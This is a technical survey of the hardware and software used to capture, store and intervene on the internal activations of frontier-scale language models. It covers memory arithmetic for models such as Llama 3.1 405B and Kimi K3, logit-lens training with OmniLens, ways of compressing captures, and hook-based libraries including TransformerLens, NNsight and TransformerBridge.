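# Infrastructure for Capturing and Serving the Activations of Frontier-Scale Models

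## What activations are and how very large models run

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every piece of text that could come next. To get those scores, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers study activations to find out how a model arrives at its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the study of how a model's internal computations, meaning its activations and the parameters that produce them, relate to its behaviour.

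Reading a small model's activations takes one graphics processor (GPU) and a few lines of code. The largest models fill several GPUs, often eight or more, and run in software that engineers designed for speed rather than for inspecting activations. Infrastructure for capturing and serving activations is the hardware and software that lets researchers read and change activations during a run, store them, and share access to them.

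### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a small one shows the parts as well as a large one. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) uses Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and the prompt "The truth is the". A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word is one token, and the last is "the".

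The model has a table with a row for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and the row for "the" is a list of 4,096 numbers. Training fixed those numbers, so they are weights. When the model processes the token, it copies this row, and the copy, called the embedding, is the token's first activation. At this point the vector is the same for every "the" in every text.

It then passes through 32 layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream. A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and if $h_\ell$ stands for the stream after layer $\ell$, Barez and colleagues write the layer as

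$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream after any layer therefore equals the embedding plus everything the attention modules and MLPs have added up to that point. Many studies capture the residual stream because a single vector per token and layer holds the accumulated result of all the computation before it. The equations leave out normalisation, a rescaling that each module applies to its input. This doesn't change the basic idea, but anyone copying activations needs to know whether the copy is taken before or after the rescaling.

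Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the stream by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares the query of "the" with the keys of all the tokens up to that point and turns the results into proportions that sum to one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

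where $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys and $d_{\text{head}}$ is their length. The head averages the values in those proportions, multiplies the average by a fourth weight matrix and adds the result to the stream. If a head gives most of its proportion to "truth", the vector at "the" now carries information about a word two places back. The four matrices are weights. The queries, keys, values and the attention pattern $A$ are activations.

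The MLP works on each token separately. In its textbook form, it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ expands the 4,096 numbers to 14,336, a nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each of these, and $W_2$ brings them back down to 4,096. Llama uses a variant with one more matrix and no $b$ terms, but its middle is just as wide. Each of the 14,336 numbers in the middle is the activation of one neuron.

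After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an output matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the program uses them to pick the next token.

Weights are the values a model has before any text arrives, and activations are the values it computes from the text. The weights take up the same space however much text the model processes, but activations accumulate with every token. How fast they accumulate determines much of the engineering.

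### Capture and intervention

Capturing an activation means copying it during a run without changing the model's computation. A researcher might run the prompt above, copy the residual stream at "the" after the sixteenth layer, and save those 4,096 numbers to a file. In NNsight, a software library that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built, the user marks a value with `.save()` and gets it back when the run ends.

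An intervention changes activations while the model is running. In the same paper's example, the user sets the activations of three MLP neurons in the seventeenth layer to 10 at the last token, and the remaining layers compute from there. Changing these three of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B is enough to make the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". Capture alone could have shown at most that these neurons tend to be active in certain texts. The intervention shows that they can affect the output, although one prompt is weak evidence of what they do in general.

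Most methods in the field consist of one or both of these operations:

- A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts some property of the text from captured activations.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can name.
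- The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to the residual stream of an earlier layer, which shows the token that would come out if the computation stopped there.
- Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures how far the output moves.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour.

These methods place very different demands on infrastructure. The logit lens needs only a few vectors, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs activations from an enormous number of tokens. Patching and steering need write access during a run, which is harder to provide than read access. Barez and colleagues caution that steering a model towards or away from refusing requests with a single direction in the residual stream does not show that this direction is the only place where the model represents refusal. To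 check for others, a researcher needs access to many layers and components.

### How a model generates text

The model first processes all of the prompt's tokens in one pass, called prefill. It can do this because each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, which are already in the prompt. The program uses the scores at the last position to pick the first new token. It then generates the rest one at a time, appending each new token to the text and running it through every layer to pick the next.

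To produce the thousand-and-first token, a model that stored nothing would have to run the previous thousand through every layer again, because attention at the newest token needs their keys and values. An inference engine (the software that runs a model for many users at high speed) avoids this by keeping the keys and values of past tokens in GPU memory, in a store called the KV cache. It does not keep old queries, residual-stream vectors or neuron activations, because later tokens do not need them.

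The KV cache thus stores activations, but not the ones that most interpretability methods use. Its contents also vary by model. DeepSeek-V3's attention keeps a compressed vector instead of full keys and values. The model card for *Kimi K3*, a very large 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 93 layers, of which only 24 use this kind of compressed attention. The other 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, which carries forward a fixed-size summary instead of a key and a value for every past token. Those layers have no softmax pattern $A$ to capture, so a study of Llama that relies on attention patterns cannot be repeated on Kimi K3 unchanged. The card also lists "Attention Residuals" as part of the design but doesn't describe them further. The name is reason to check whether the residual stream is still a plain running sum before treating it as one.

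The model produces a prompt's activations in one large block, but it produces a generated answer's activations one token at a time over hundreds or thousands of passes. Code that captures the answer's activations has to run on every pass.

### Why one model fills many GPUs

A model's weights have to be in GPU memory while it runs, and their size is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest Llama 3.1 model, has 405 billion parameters, so at 16 bits (two bytes) each, its weights take up 810 gigabytes (GB). An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre GPU, holds 80 GB, so the weights alone need eleven of them, and the usual server has eight. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that a laboratory with such GPUs can manage models of up to about 70 billion parameters, but that larger ones are much harder because they are split across several machines and the experiment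 code has to handle the split.

Quantization shrinks a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. At 8 bits, Llama 3.1 405B takes 405 GB and fits in one eight-GPU server with room for a KV cache. At 4 bits it takes about 203 GB. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so 4-bit formats add a scale factor for each small block of weights. The scale factors take space, and developers may leave some parts of a model at higher precision. Mistral Large 4, with 1.05 trillion parameters, would take 525 GB at exactly 4 bits per weight, but Lautier, in *Mistral Large 4*, gives about 610 GB for the actual file and reports that its developer asks for four of NVIDIA's newer B200 or B300 GPUs to run it. Others have compressed the same model to 233 GB at 1 bit, and Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of what this loses.

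Precision also matters to interpretability because a model with rounded weights computes slightly different activations from the original, so a result from a 4-bit copy strictly applies only to that copy. Some models have no higher-precision original to study instead. Moonshot AI, for example, trained Kimi K3 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations from the fine-tuning stage onward.

The mixture-of-experts design also separates a model's total size from the computation needed to run it. Llama 3.1 405B is dense, meaning every token passes through every weight matrix. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers have many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Mistral Large 4 uses four of 128 experts for each token, plus one shared expert that processes every token, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896, plus two shared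 experts.

Developers therefore publish two parameter counts. The number of active parameters, those used to compute one token, determines the amount of arithmetic. The total determines the memory required, because the next token may go to any expert, so all of them have to be in memory. Kimi K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but uses roughly a quarter as many per token. A neuron in an expert has an activation only for the tokens that the router sends to that expert. An experiment like the one with the three neurons could fail on such a model because the token went to other experts, so it helps to capture which experts the router selects as well.

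### Models of frontier scale

"Frontier-scale" here means hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Five models illustrate the range. The memory figures are the parameter count multiplied by the bytes per parameter, and they exclude scale factors, KV cache and all other memory use.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Downloadable since |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
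| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 405 billion | all | 810 GB | 203 GB | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | December 2024 |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 1,488 GB | 372 GB | June 2026 |
| Mistral Large 4 (Mistral AI) | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 2,100 GB | 525 GB | October 2026 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | July 2026 |

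The parameter counts for the three 2026 models come from their developers, in GLM-5-Team's *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* (2026), Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* and Moonshot AI's model card. For GLM-5.2, SemiAnalysis and NVIDIA instead give 753 billion, the count of numbers in the released file. For Mistral Large 4, news.at cites the model card for about 52 billion active parameters, while Mistral AI's documentation gives 49 billion. Neither difference changes how many GPUs a researcher needs.

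All five are open-weight models, so anyone with enough disk space can download them. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) dates the Kimi K3 weights to 27 July, and *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the Mistral release on 29 October. A week later, Moonshot AI released the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Mistral's licence allows further training and commercial use, but news.at reports that anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence. Anyone planning a shared research service would need to read that term closely.

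When serving software runs a model, each layer writes its activations to GPU memory, the next layer uses them, and the program then reuses that memory, usually within milliseconds. A GPU already full of weights and KV cache has little room to keep them. Training software keeps many activations for a while because it needs them to work out how to adjust the weights, which serving software doesn't do. Apart from the KV cache, ordinary serving leaves behind only the text. Even if a researcher has the weights and enough GPUs to hold them, someone still has to write code that copies an activation from whichever GPU holds it before the memory is reused, and find somewhere to store the copy.

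## How many bytes activations take

The size of a capture is a product of five numbers:

$$\text{bytes} = T \times L \times S \times w \times b.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, $L$ the number of layers, $S$ the number of sites captured in each layer, $w$ the width of a site (how many numbers it holds per token) and $b$ the bytes per number. A site is a place where code can copy activations, such as the residual stream at the end of a layer or the middle of an MLP. Sites of different widths need separate calculations.

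In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) apply the same formula to a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B. At 16 bits per value, one site across all layers takes 1.97 GB for 1,500 tokens, or two to three pages of text. They capture three sites (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream), for a total of about 5.9 GB.

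### Llama 3.1 405B, site by site

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists the 405B model as having 126 layers, a residual stream of 16,384 numbers, an MLP width of 53,248 and 128 attention heads. It gives the vocabulary size as 128,000 tokens, rounded from 128,256.

At two bytes per number, the residual stream of one token takes 32,768 bytes at one layer and about 4.1 MB at all 126 layers. The token itself fits in four bytes, so the activations from all layers take about a million times as much space as the text. A thousand tokens take 4.1 GB, and a billion take 4.1 petabytes (PB). Training a sparse autoencoder on a single layer requires only that layer's activations, which take about 33 terabytes (TB) for a billion tokens.

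| Site, at all 126 layers | Numbers per token and layer | Per token | Prompt of 2,048 tokens | Text of 300,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache | 2,048 | 0.5 MB | 1.1 GB | 155 GB |
| Residual stream | 16,384 | 4.1 MB | 8.5 GB | 1.2 TB |
| MLP hidden layer | 53,248 | 13.4 MB | 27 GB | 4.0 TB |
| Scores for the whole vocabulary | 128,256 | 32 MB | 66 GB | 9.7 TB |
| Attention patterns | 128 × length of text | grows with the text | 135 GB | 2,900 TB |

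Attention patterns are large because each head computes a proportion for every pair of tokens. Doubling the prompt to 4,096 tokens quadruples the total to 541 GB. Half of each pattern is zeros because no token attends to later ones, so omitting the zeros halves these sizes. Even without the zeros, the patterns take up more space than the residual stream once the prompt exceeds about 256 tokens.

The KV cache is an eighth the size of the residual stream. Meta's engineers had the 128 heads share eight sets of keys and values, partly to keep this cache small, and each key or value has 128 numbers, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). That gives 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token and layer. A server sized for the KV cache therefore has far less memory set aside than a full capture needs.

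A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how many bytes its activations take. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B and needs more GPUs to run, but *LIMINAL* (2025) lists only 61 layers and a width of 7,168 for it. Recording its residual stream therefore takes 0.87 MB of disk per token, about a fifth of what Llama's takes.

### Projecting every layer into the vocabulary

At each layer of Llama 3.1 405B, the logit lens turns 16,384 numbers into 128,256 scores, about 7.8 times as many. The ratio is larger for smaller models, reaching 31 for the 8B model, because all the Llama 3.1 models share a vocabulary.

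Storing all those scores is unnecessary because they can be recomputed from the residual vector and the output matrix. Desai and colleagues keep the vectors and project them after generation ends. They report that this and other design choices together reduce activation memory by up to a factor of seven compared with an existing logit-lens tool.

Training a lens is harder. The plain logit lens can decode early layers badly, because the output matrix was trained to decode only the last one. A trained lens first passes the vector through a learned map, called a translator, which is trained to bring the lens's prediction close to the model's final one. Closeness is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. Computing it in the ordinary way requires holding two distributions over all 128,256 tokens in GPU memory for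 every position in the text. The translators are also large. A full one for Llama 3.1 405B is a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix, and 126 of them have 33.8 billion parameters in total.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduce both costs with a system called OmniLens. Its translator is

$$\mathcal{L} = I + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $I$ leaves the vector unchanged, $A$ squeezes it from the model's width $d$ down to $r$ numbers, $B$ expands those back to $d$, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. With its offset, a translator then has $2dr + d$ parameters instead of $d^2 + d$. At $r = 64$, the 126 translators for the 405B model shrink to 266 million parameters, about 127 times fewer. Training needs 12 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weight, its gradient and two running averages. For Llama 3.3 70B with lenses at 482 places, that comes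 to 388 GB with full translators and 6.1 GB with the small ones.

The small translators lose some accuracy. On GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, their top token matched that of the full translators 89% of the time at the last layer, but only 57% at the first. Researchers who care about early layers would want a larger $r$.

To shrink the vocabulary cost, OmniLens computes the loss on selected tokens only. One version, Top-k, keeps the $k$ tokens that the model itself rates most likely and ignores the rest. The other, Top-k+IS, also draws a random sample from the remaining tokens and weights it so that the result is correct on average. It still needs the sum over the whole vocabulary that turns scores into probabilities, so it works through the vocabulary in chunks and discards each chunk's scores once it has added them up. On GPT-2 Small, Pettyjohn and colleagues measured:

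| Loss computed on | Peak GPU memory | KL at last layer | KL averaged over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vocabulary | 16.3 GB | 0.043 | 0.600 |
| Top 256 tokens | 4.7 GB | 0.054 | 1.053 |
| Top 256 and 256 sampled | 8.2 GB | 0.067 | 0.637 |

Top-k saves the most memory and does well at the last layer, but its average across layers is much worse because it fits the early layers badly. Top-k+IS uses more memory but stays close to the full loss on average.

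Even with selected tokens, a careless implementation can use up all the memory saved. For example, if each position needs its own 512 rows of the output matrix, copying those rows for 8,192 positions takes 68.7 GB at a width of 4,096. Pettyjohn and colleagues wrote a GPU routine that computes each score without making the copy, which reduced peak memory for that step to 0.15 GB.

For Llama 3 8B on a 40 GB GPU, the full loss ran out of memory beyond 2,048 tokens of text, while both selective losses worked at 4,096 and failed at 8,192. At 70B, with short texts and small batches, the full loss also fitted, using 35.5 GB against 34.7 GB for Top-k+IS, so the small translators made that run possible without a selective loss.

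Pettyjohn and colleagues also ran eight training steps on Llama 3.1 405B, using 96 GPUs with 40 GB of memory each, one lens per layer and texts of 256 tokens. Memory use peaked at 37.1 GB per GPU, and each step took about five and a half minutes. They present this only as a test showing that the software can load, split and train at this scale, because eight steps are far too few to produce a useful lens.

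### Making a capture smaller

The simplest way to save space is to capture fewer layers. One layer of Llama 3.1 405B takes 1/126 of the space of all of them, and one is enough for many probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They recommend saving activations to disk for single-layer probes, and note that storage and loading time grow with every layer added. But a single saved layer can't show where in the model a piece of information first appears, and if that layer was a poor choice, researchers have to run the model again to capture another.

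Saving activations from fewer sites risks losing information that matters. A researcher who keeps only the residual stream can't tell whether a layer's update came from attention or the MLP. Pettyjohn and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the MLP outputs showed the weakest signs of toxic language through the lens, yet changing them reduced toxic output the most. Across types of site, the ranking by visibility through the lens and the ranking by effect on output were negatively correlated (−0.43). This result covers one behaviour in one model, but it is a good reason not to discard a site just because its signal through a lens is weak.

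A third option is to keep all the layers but only some token positions, such as the last token of the prompt. The last position is useful for studying what the model is about to answer, because it has to carry the information the model uses for its next token. Activations from the last position alone can't show which earlier sentence that information came from.

Storing activations at lower precision saves space while keeping every position and layer. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the space, as *BitSparse* (2026) notes, which brings the residual stream of Llama 3.1 405B to about 2.1 MB per token. *SPARQLe* (2026) describes a compact format for running quantized models that can shrink 8-bit activations further without adding error. Many of these activations are small enough to fit in 4 bits. The format stores the low four bits of every value, one bit to mark whether the value needs more,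 and the high four bits only where it does. If a share $s$ of the values fits in 4 bits, this saves $(4s-1)/8$ of the space, which is a quarter when three quarters of the values fit and nothing when only a quarter do.

Rounding to 8 bits adds error. This may not affect a probe that separates two large groups of texts, but researchers often subtract the activations of two nearly identical prompts, and the rounding error can then be as large as the difference they want to measure. BitSparse saves space without rounding by storing only the non-zero values in MLPs that use ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. Llama's MLPs use a smoother function that rarely gives an exact zero, so BitSparse doesn't help with Llama.

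Computing a summary on the GPU and discarding the activations saves the most space. A probe score is one number, while the residual stream has 16,384. The output of a sparse autoencoder with 100 active features takes about 600 bytes per token (four for each feature's index and two for its strength), compared with 32,768 for the residual stream. For the logit lens, Desai and colleagues save only the top few tokens at each layer. They compute probabilities over only those tokens, so the saved file doesn't show how much probability the model gave to all the others.

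An average of the activations over all tokens takes the same space however long the text is. A linear probe that averages its scores gives the same result if it is applied to this average instead. But Kramár and colleagues found that this kind of probe does badly on long inputs, because the surrounding text dilutes a short harmful passage. Their alternatives take the highest score at any token, or in any window of ten tokens, and neither can be computed from a stored average. The GPU can keep a running maximum just as easily as an average, but only for a probe that is already trained.

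### A transcript of 300,000 tokens

An agent transcript contains the instructions a model received for a task, the text it wrote, and every file and search result it read while using tools. A transcript can realistically run to several hundred thousand tokens, and researchers would like to know where in it the model went wrong. Llama 3.1 405B accepts only about 128,000 tokens, so the figures here are for a model with the same dimensions but a longer limit.

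The residual stream at all layers takes 1.2 TB, almost twice the total memory of a server with eight 80 GB GPUs. With an 8-bit copy of the model (405 GB) and a 16-bit KV cache for the transcript (155 GB) loaded, that server has 80 GB left, enough for at most eight layers, or sixteen if the activations are captured at half the precision.

One layer at 16 bits takes 9.8 GB, which is easy to store, but a thousand such transcripts take 9.8 TB. Kramár and colleagues had trouble at this scale even with Google's hardware. Their long-text evaluation data didn't fit on one node of Google's AI chips, so they spread it over many ordinary processors. Training on long texts cost more than ten times as much as training on short ones for similar results, so they trained on short texts and designed probes that would carry over to long ones.

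For a single transcript, the most practical plan is to run the model twice. The first pass captures one layer at every token, and a probe picks out the passages worth a closer look. The second pass captures every layer at, say, 2,000 chosen tokens, which takes 8.3 GB. The drawbacks are the extra run and the reliance on the probe, which finds only what it was trained to find, in a layer chosen beforehand. If the model's mistake began in a passage the probe didn't flag, the detailed capture will miss it.

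This plan doesn't make attention patterns practical to store. A single head's pattern over 300,000 tokens takes 180 GB, and the model has 16,128 heads. Capturing the patterns for only the 2,000 chosen tokens still takes 19 TB, because each of them has a proportion for every token before it, up to 300,000. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) proposes keeping only each head's strongest connections, so that memory grows with the length of the text instead of its square. That would lose any effect that a head spreads thinly over thousands of tokens. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that most interpretability research avoids the problem by using short prompts. It describes studying contexts of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge, and a long agent transcript is several times that length.

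## Hooks and the libraries built on them

Copying one layer's activations, or changing three neurons, takes a few lines of code when the model runs in PyTorch, the framework behind most open-weight models. PyTorch treats a model as a tree of modules, which are objects that hold weights and have a `forward` method that turns an input into an output. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual PyTorch implementation of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layer modules. Each contains an attention module and an MLP module, and these contain a module for every weight matrix. The user can attach a function called a forward hook to a module, and PyTorch calls it each time the module finishes.

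### Registering, calling and removing a hook

This code copies the output of the MLP in the sixteenth layer (Python counts from zero):

```python
saved = []

def copy_output(module, inputs, output):
    saved.append(output.detach().cpu())

mlp = model.model.layers[15].mlp
handle = mlp.register_forward_hook(copy_output)
model(**tokens)
handle.remove()
```

Registering the hook stores the function in a dictionary under an id number and returns a handle that holds the id. Later, when the model runs, PyTorch calls the MLP's `forward` method and then every function in the dictionary, passing each one the module, its inputs and its output. Here the function uses `.detach()` to drop the bookkeeping that PyTorch keeps for training, then copies the output to ordinary memory with `.cpu()`. If it appended `output` itself, the list would hold a reference to the original tensor. The GPU then couldn't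 reuse that memory, and later code that edited the tensor in place would also change the saved activation.

`handle.remove()` deletes the hook function from the dictionary. If a user forgets to call it in a notebook, the hook keeps running in every later experiment. A leftover hook that only copies activations wastes memory, but one that changes them corrupts later results without raising an error.

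Whether a hook reads or intervenes depends on its return value. The documentation of the global version of the function, PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, gives the rule: a hook returns either nothing or a modified output, and a modified output replaces the original. The function above returns nothing, so the run continues unchanged. This one intervenes:

```python
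def silence_last_token(module, inputs, output):
    changed = output.clone()
    changed[:, -1, :] = 0
    return changed
```

When this hook is attached to the same MLP, it removes everything the MLP would have added to the residual stream at the last token, and the remaining sixteen layers compute from the altered stream.

A related type, the forward pre-hook, runs before the module and can change its input. The three-neuron experiment that turned "truth" into "lie" needs one, because the neurons' activations are the input to the MLP's last matrix. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues show the experiment written in six lines with a plain PyTorch hook and in three with NNsight.

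By default, a hook receives only the inputs that the calling code passes by position. Hugging Face's Llama code passes the hidden state to its attention module by name, so a hook there gets an empty list of inputs. Registering the hook with `with_kwargs=True` gives it the named inputs as well. A hook also runs on every forward pass, and generating an answer takes many passes, so the example appends to a list.

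### What a hook cannot see

A hook reads a module's input and output. It can't read values the module computes in between unless they are the input or output of a submodule.

Hooks on modules miss several intermediate values in Llama's attention. The matrices that produce queries, keys and values are modules, so a hook can read their outputs. The code then rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on each token's position, a step known as rotary position embedding (RoPE). An ordinary function does this, so a hook can't read the rotated queries and keys that the model compares. It also can't read the attention scores or the softmax pattern, which are computed between modules. The next value it can read is the weighted average of the value vectors, because that is the input to attention's last matrix.

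A hook on a neighbouring module can sometimes capture a value that no module outputs. For example, the residual stream between attention and MLP is computed by a plain addition rather than a module, but it is also the input to the layer's second normalisation. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, reads it there, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package*.

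Fused kernels are harder to get around. A kernel is a program that runs on the GPU, and a fused kernel combines several operations, keeping the intermediate values in the chip's small, fast memory. Fused attention kernels process the text in blocks and never write the full set of attention weights to GPU memory, so the weights can't be copied even by rewriting the surrounding Python code. The usual remedy is to switch to "eager" attention, which computes each step separately. TransformerLens' code for the Apertus model, in the *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures* package, forces this setting so that hooks can get the attention weights. Eager attention needs memory that grows quadratically with the length of the text, which fused kernels were designed to avoid, and its results can differ from the fused version's in the last digits.

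### Rewriting the model with named access points

When Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022, he reimplemented the transformer to make its activations easier to extract. According to the source code, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, extracting weights from ordinary implementations is fairly easy, but extracting activations is much harder. The library's `HookedTransformer` class passes every value of interest through a hook point, a module that returns its input unchanged. Attention scores and patterns each have a hook point, so an ordinary PyTorch hook can reach them.

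The names are the same for every model. `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` is the attention pattern of the first layer in GPT-2 and in Llama alike. The function `run_with_cache` attaches a copying hook to each point, runs the model and returns the output with a dictionary of activations:

```python
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(
    tokens,
    names_filter=lambda name: name.endswith("hook_resid_post"),
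)
```

The optional `names_filter` accepts a name, a list of names or, as here, a function that picks names. This filter keeps only the residual stream after every layer, which takes 1.1 GB for a 2,048-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B at the library's default of 32 bits per number. The attention scores and patterns of all layers would take another 34 GB.

The filter reduces what the library stores, but not what the model computes. HookedTransformer calculates attention in separate steps so that hooks can read the intermediate results, which means each layer builds a full attention pattern even when it hasn't been requested. For the layer being computed, the pattern takes up 0.5 GB at 2,048 tokens and 137 GB at 32,768 tokens. The latter exceeds the memory of an 80 GB GPU, even though the model's weights easily fit on one.

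HookedTransformer also rewrites the weights by default. Normalisation rescales a vector to $\hat{x}$, multiplies it by learned weights $\gamma$ and, in models like GPT-2, adds a learned offset $\beta$. The next matrix $W$ can absorb both:

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b).$$

After this "folding", the logit lens and similar methods no longer need to treat $\gamma$ and $\beta$ separately. The library also subtracts the mean from weights that write to the residual stream, which is harmless in GPT-2 because its normalisation would subtract the mean anyway. These changes alter some of the model's activations but leave its predictions the same apart from rounding. A probe trained on residual vectors from the original GPT-2 may therefore fail on vectors from HookedTransformer.

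Mistakes in the rewriting are a more serious danger, because a slightly wrong transformer still produces fluent text. Version 2.8.1 corrected a constant that sets the speed of the rotary rotation in Llama 3.1, according to TransformerLens' *Releases*. Until then, anyone who used the library to study attention in those models was working with slightly wrong positions. According to the notes for version 2.9.0, which Safety CLI reproduces, a number of models behave more like their versions in Transformers as of that release. This is a reason to check which version an older paper used.

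### Wrapping the original code

Other libraries leave the developer's model code alone and make hooks more convenient. Baukit, which David Bau released in 2022, provides utilities for tracing and editing activations in local models. Pyvene users list their interventions in a configuration, and the library attaches the hooks. It can also run on top of NNsight. With NNsight, users can access every module's inputs and outputs within a single block of code, whether the model runs locally or on a remote server. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say it can express any experiment that plain PyTorch hooks can.

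These libraries work on a new architecture as soon as its PyTorch code exists. They run the developer's own implementation of the model, so nobody has to check a second one against it. They copy only the values the user asks for, and the model can keep its fused kernels as long as the experiment doesn't need the values inside them. Loading also takes less memory. A library that rearranges weights into its own layout may need room for two copies during the conversion, or about 1.6 TB for Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a loading method that never needs more memory than the size of the model.

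What the user gives up is uniform names. TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Specification* lists the names that Hugging Face's code uses, and they differ from model to model:

| Part | GPT-2 | Llama | TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | `transformer.wte` | `model.embed_tokens` | `embed` |
| List of layers | `transformer.h` | `model.layers` | `blocks` |
| Attention, within a layer | `attn` | `self_attn` | `attn` |
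| Last matrix of the MLP | `mlp.c_proj` | `mlp.down_proj` | `mlp.out` |
| Final normalisation | `transformer.ln_f` | `model.norm` | `ln_final` |

Layouts also differ. GPT-2 computes queries, keys and values with one matrix, so a hook gets a single tensor three times as wide as the residual stream, and the user has to split it. These differences hardly matter in a study of one model, but a comparison of ten models needs ten sets of names, and a wrong name can return a different activation with the expected shape.

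Speed is a weak reason to prefer either design. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed the four libraries on a machine with four H100 GPUs, using activation patching on 32 prompts from a standard test called indirect object identification. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to a shop, John gives a drink to someone, and the model should name Mary. The times are in seconds:

| Library | Loading Llama-3.1-8B | Patching GPT2-XL | Patching Gemma-7B | Patching Llama-3.1-8B |
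|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 4.5 | 0.073 | 0.220 | 0.352 |
| pyvene | 5.7 | 0.074 | 0.222 | 0.348 |
| NNsight | 6.0 | 0.073 | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| TransformerLens | 20.6 | 0.205 | 0.208 | 0.332 |

TransformerLens took almost three times as long to patch GPT2-XL, but was marginally the fastest on the two larger models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say its slow loading probably comes from converting the weights to its standard format, and conclude that local users should choose a library by features and ease of use. These 2024 results are for older versions of all four libraries. TransformerLens no longer converts weights by default, so the 20.6-second loading time may well be out of date. The largest model tested had 8.5 billion parameters, so the results don't cover models that need several GPUs.

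### TransformerBridge

In April 2026 TransformerLens itself moved to wrapping. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) calls adding new models the biggest pain point of the earlier versions. Developers had to fit every architecture into the library's single implementation, so support for new models lagged and requests piled up. Bryce Meyer, then the maintainer, wrote in a funding request on Manifund that version 2 supported about 200 models. Over 500 public repositories depended on the library at the time, so abandoning its interface would have broken a lot of research code.

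The new class, `TransformerBridge`, keeps Hugging Face's model and puts the familiar names on top. For each architecture, a contributor writes an adapter with three parts:

- settings, such as which kind of normalisation the model uses
- a map from TransformerLens names to Hugging Face modules
- rules for reshaping weights, for example to separate the attention heads

The map for a Llama-like model is about thirty lines long, and many recent models are close enough to Llama to reuse most of it.

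Hook names have also changed. The residual stream entering the first layer used to be `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. An alias layer translates the old names, and Larson expects it to last through all 3.x versions but perhaps not into 4.0. The bridge leaves the weights as the developer published them. Anyone who relies on folded and centred weights has to call `enable_compatibility_mode()`, and an old logit-lens notebook upgraded without that call may produce different numbers with no warning.

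The new names also need care. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes `attn.hook_out` as the residual stream after attention and gives `hook_resid_mid` as its old name. In the code, `hook_resid_mid` points to the input of the second normalisation, which is the residual stream with attention's output already added, while `attn.hook_out` is normally only that output. Both have the same shape, so using the wrong one raises no error.

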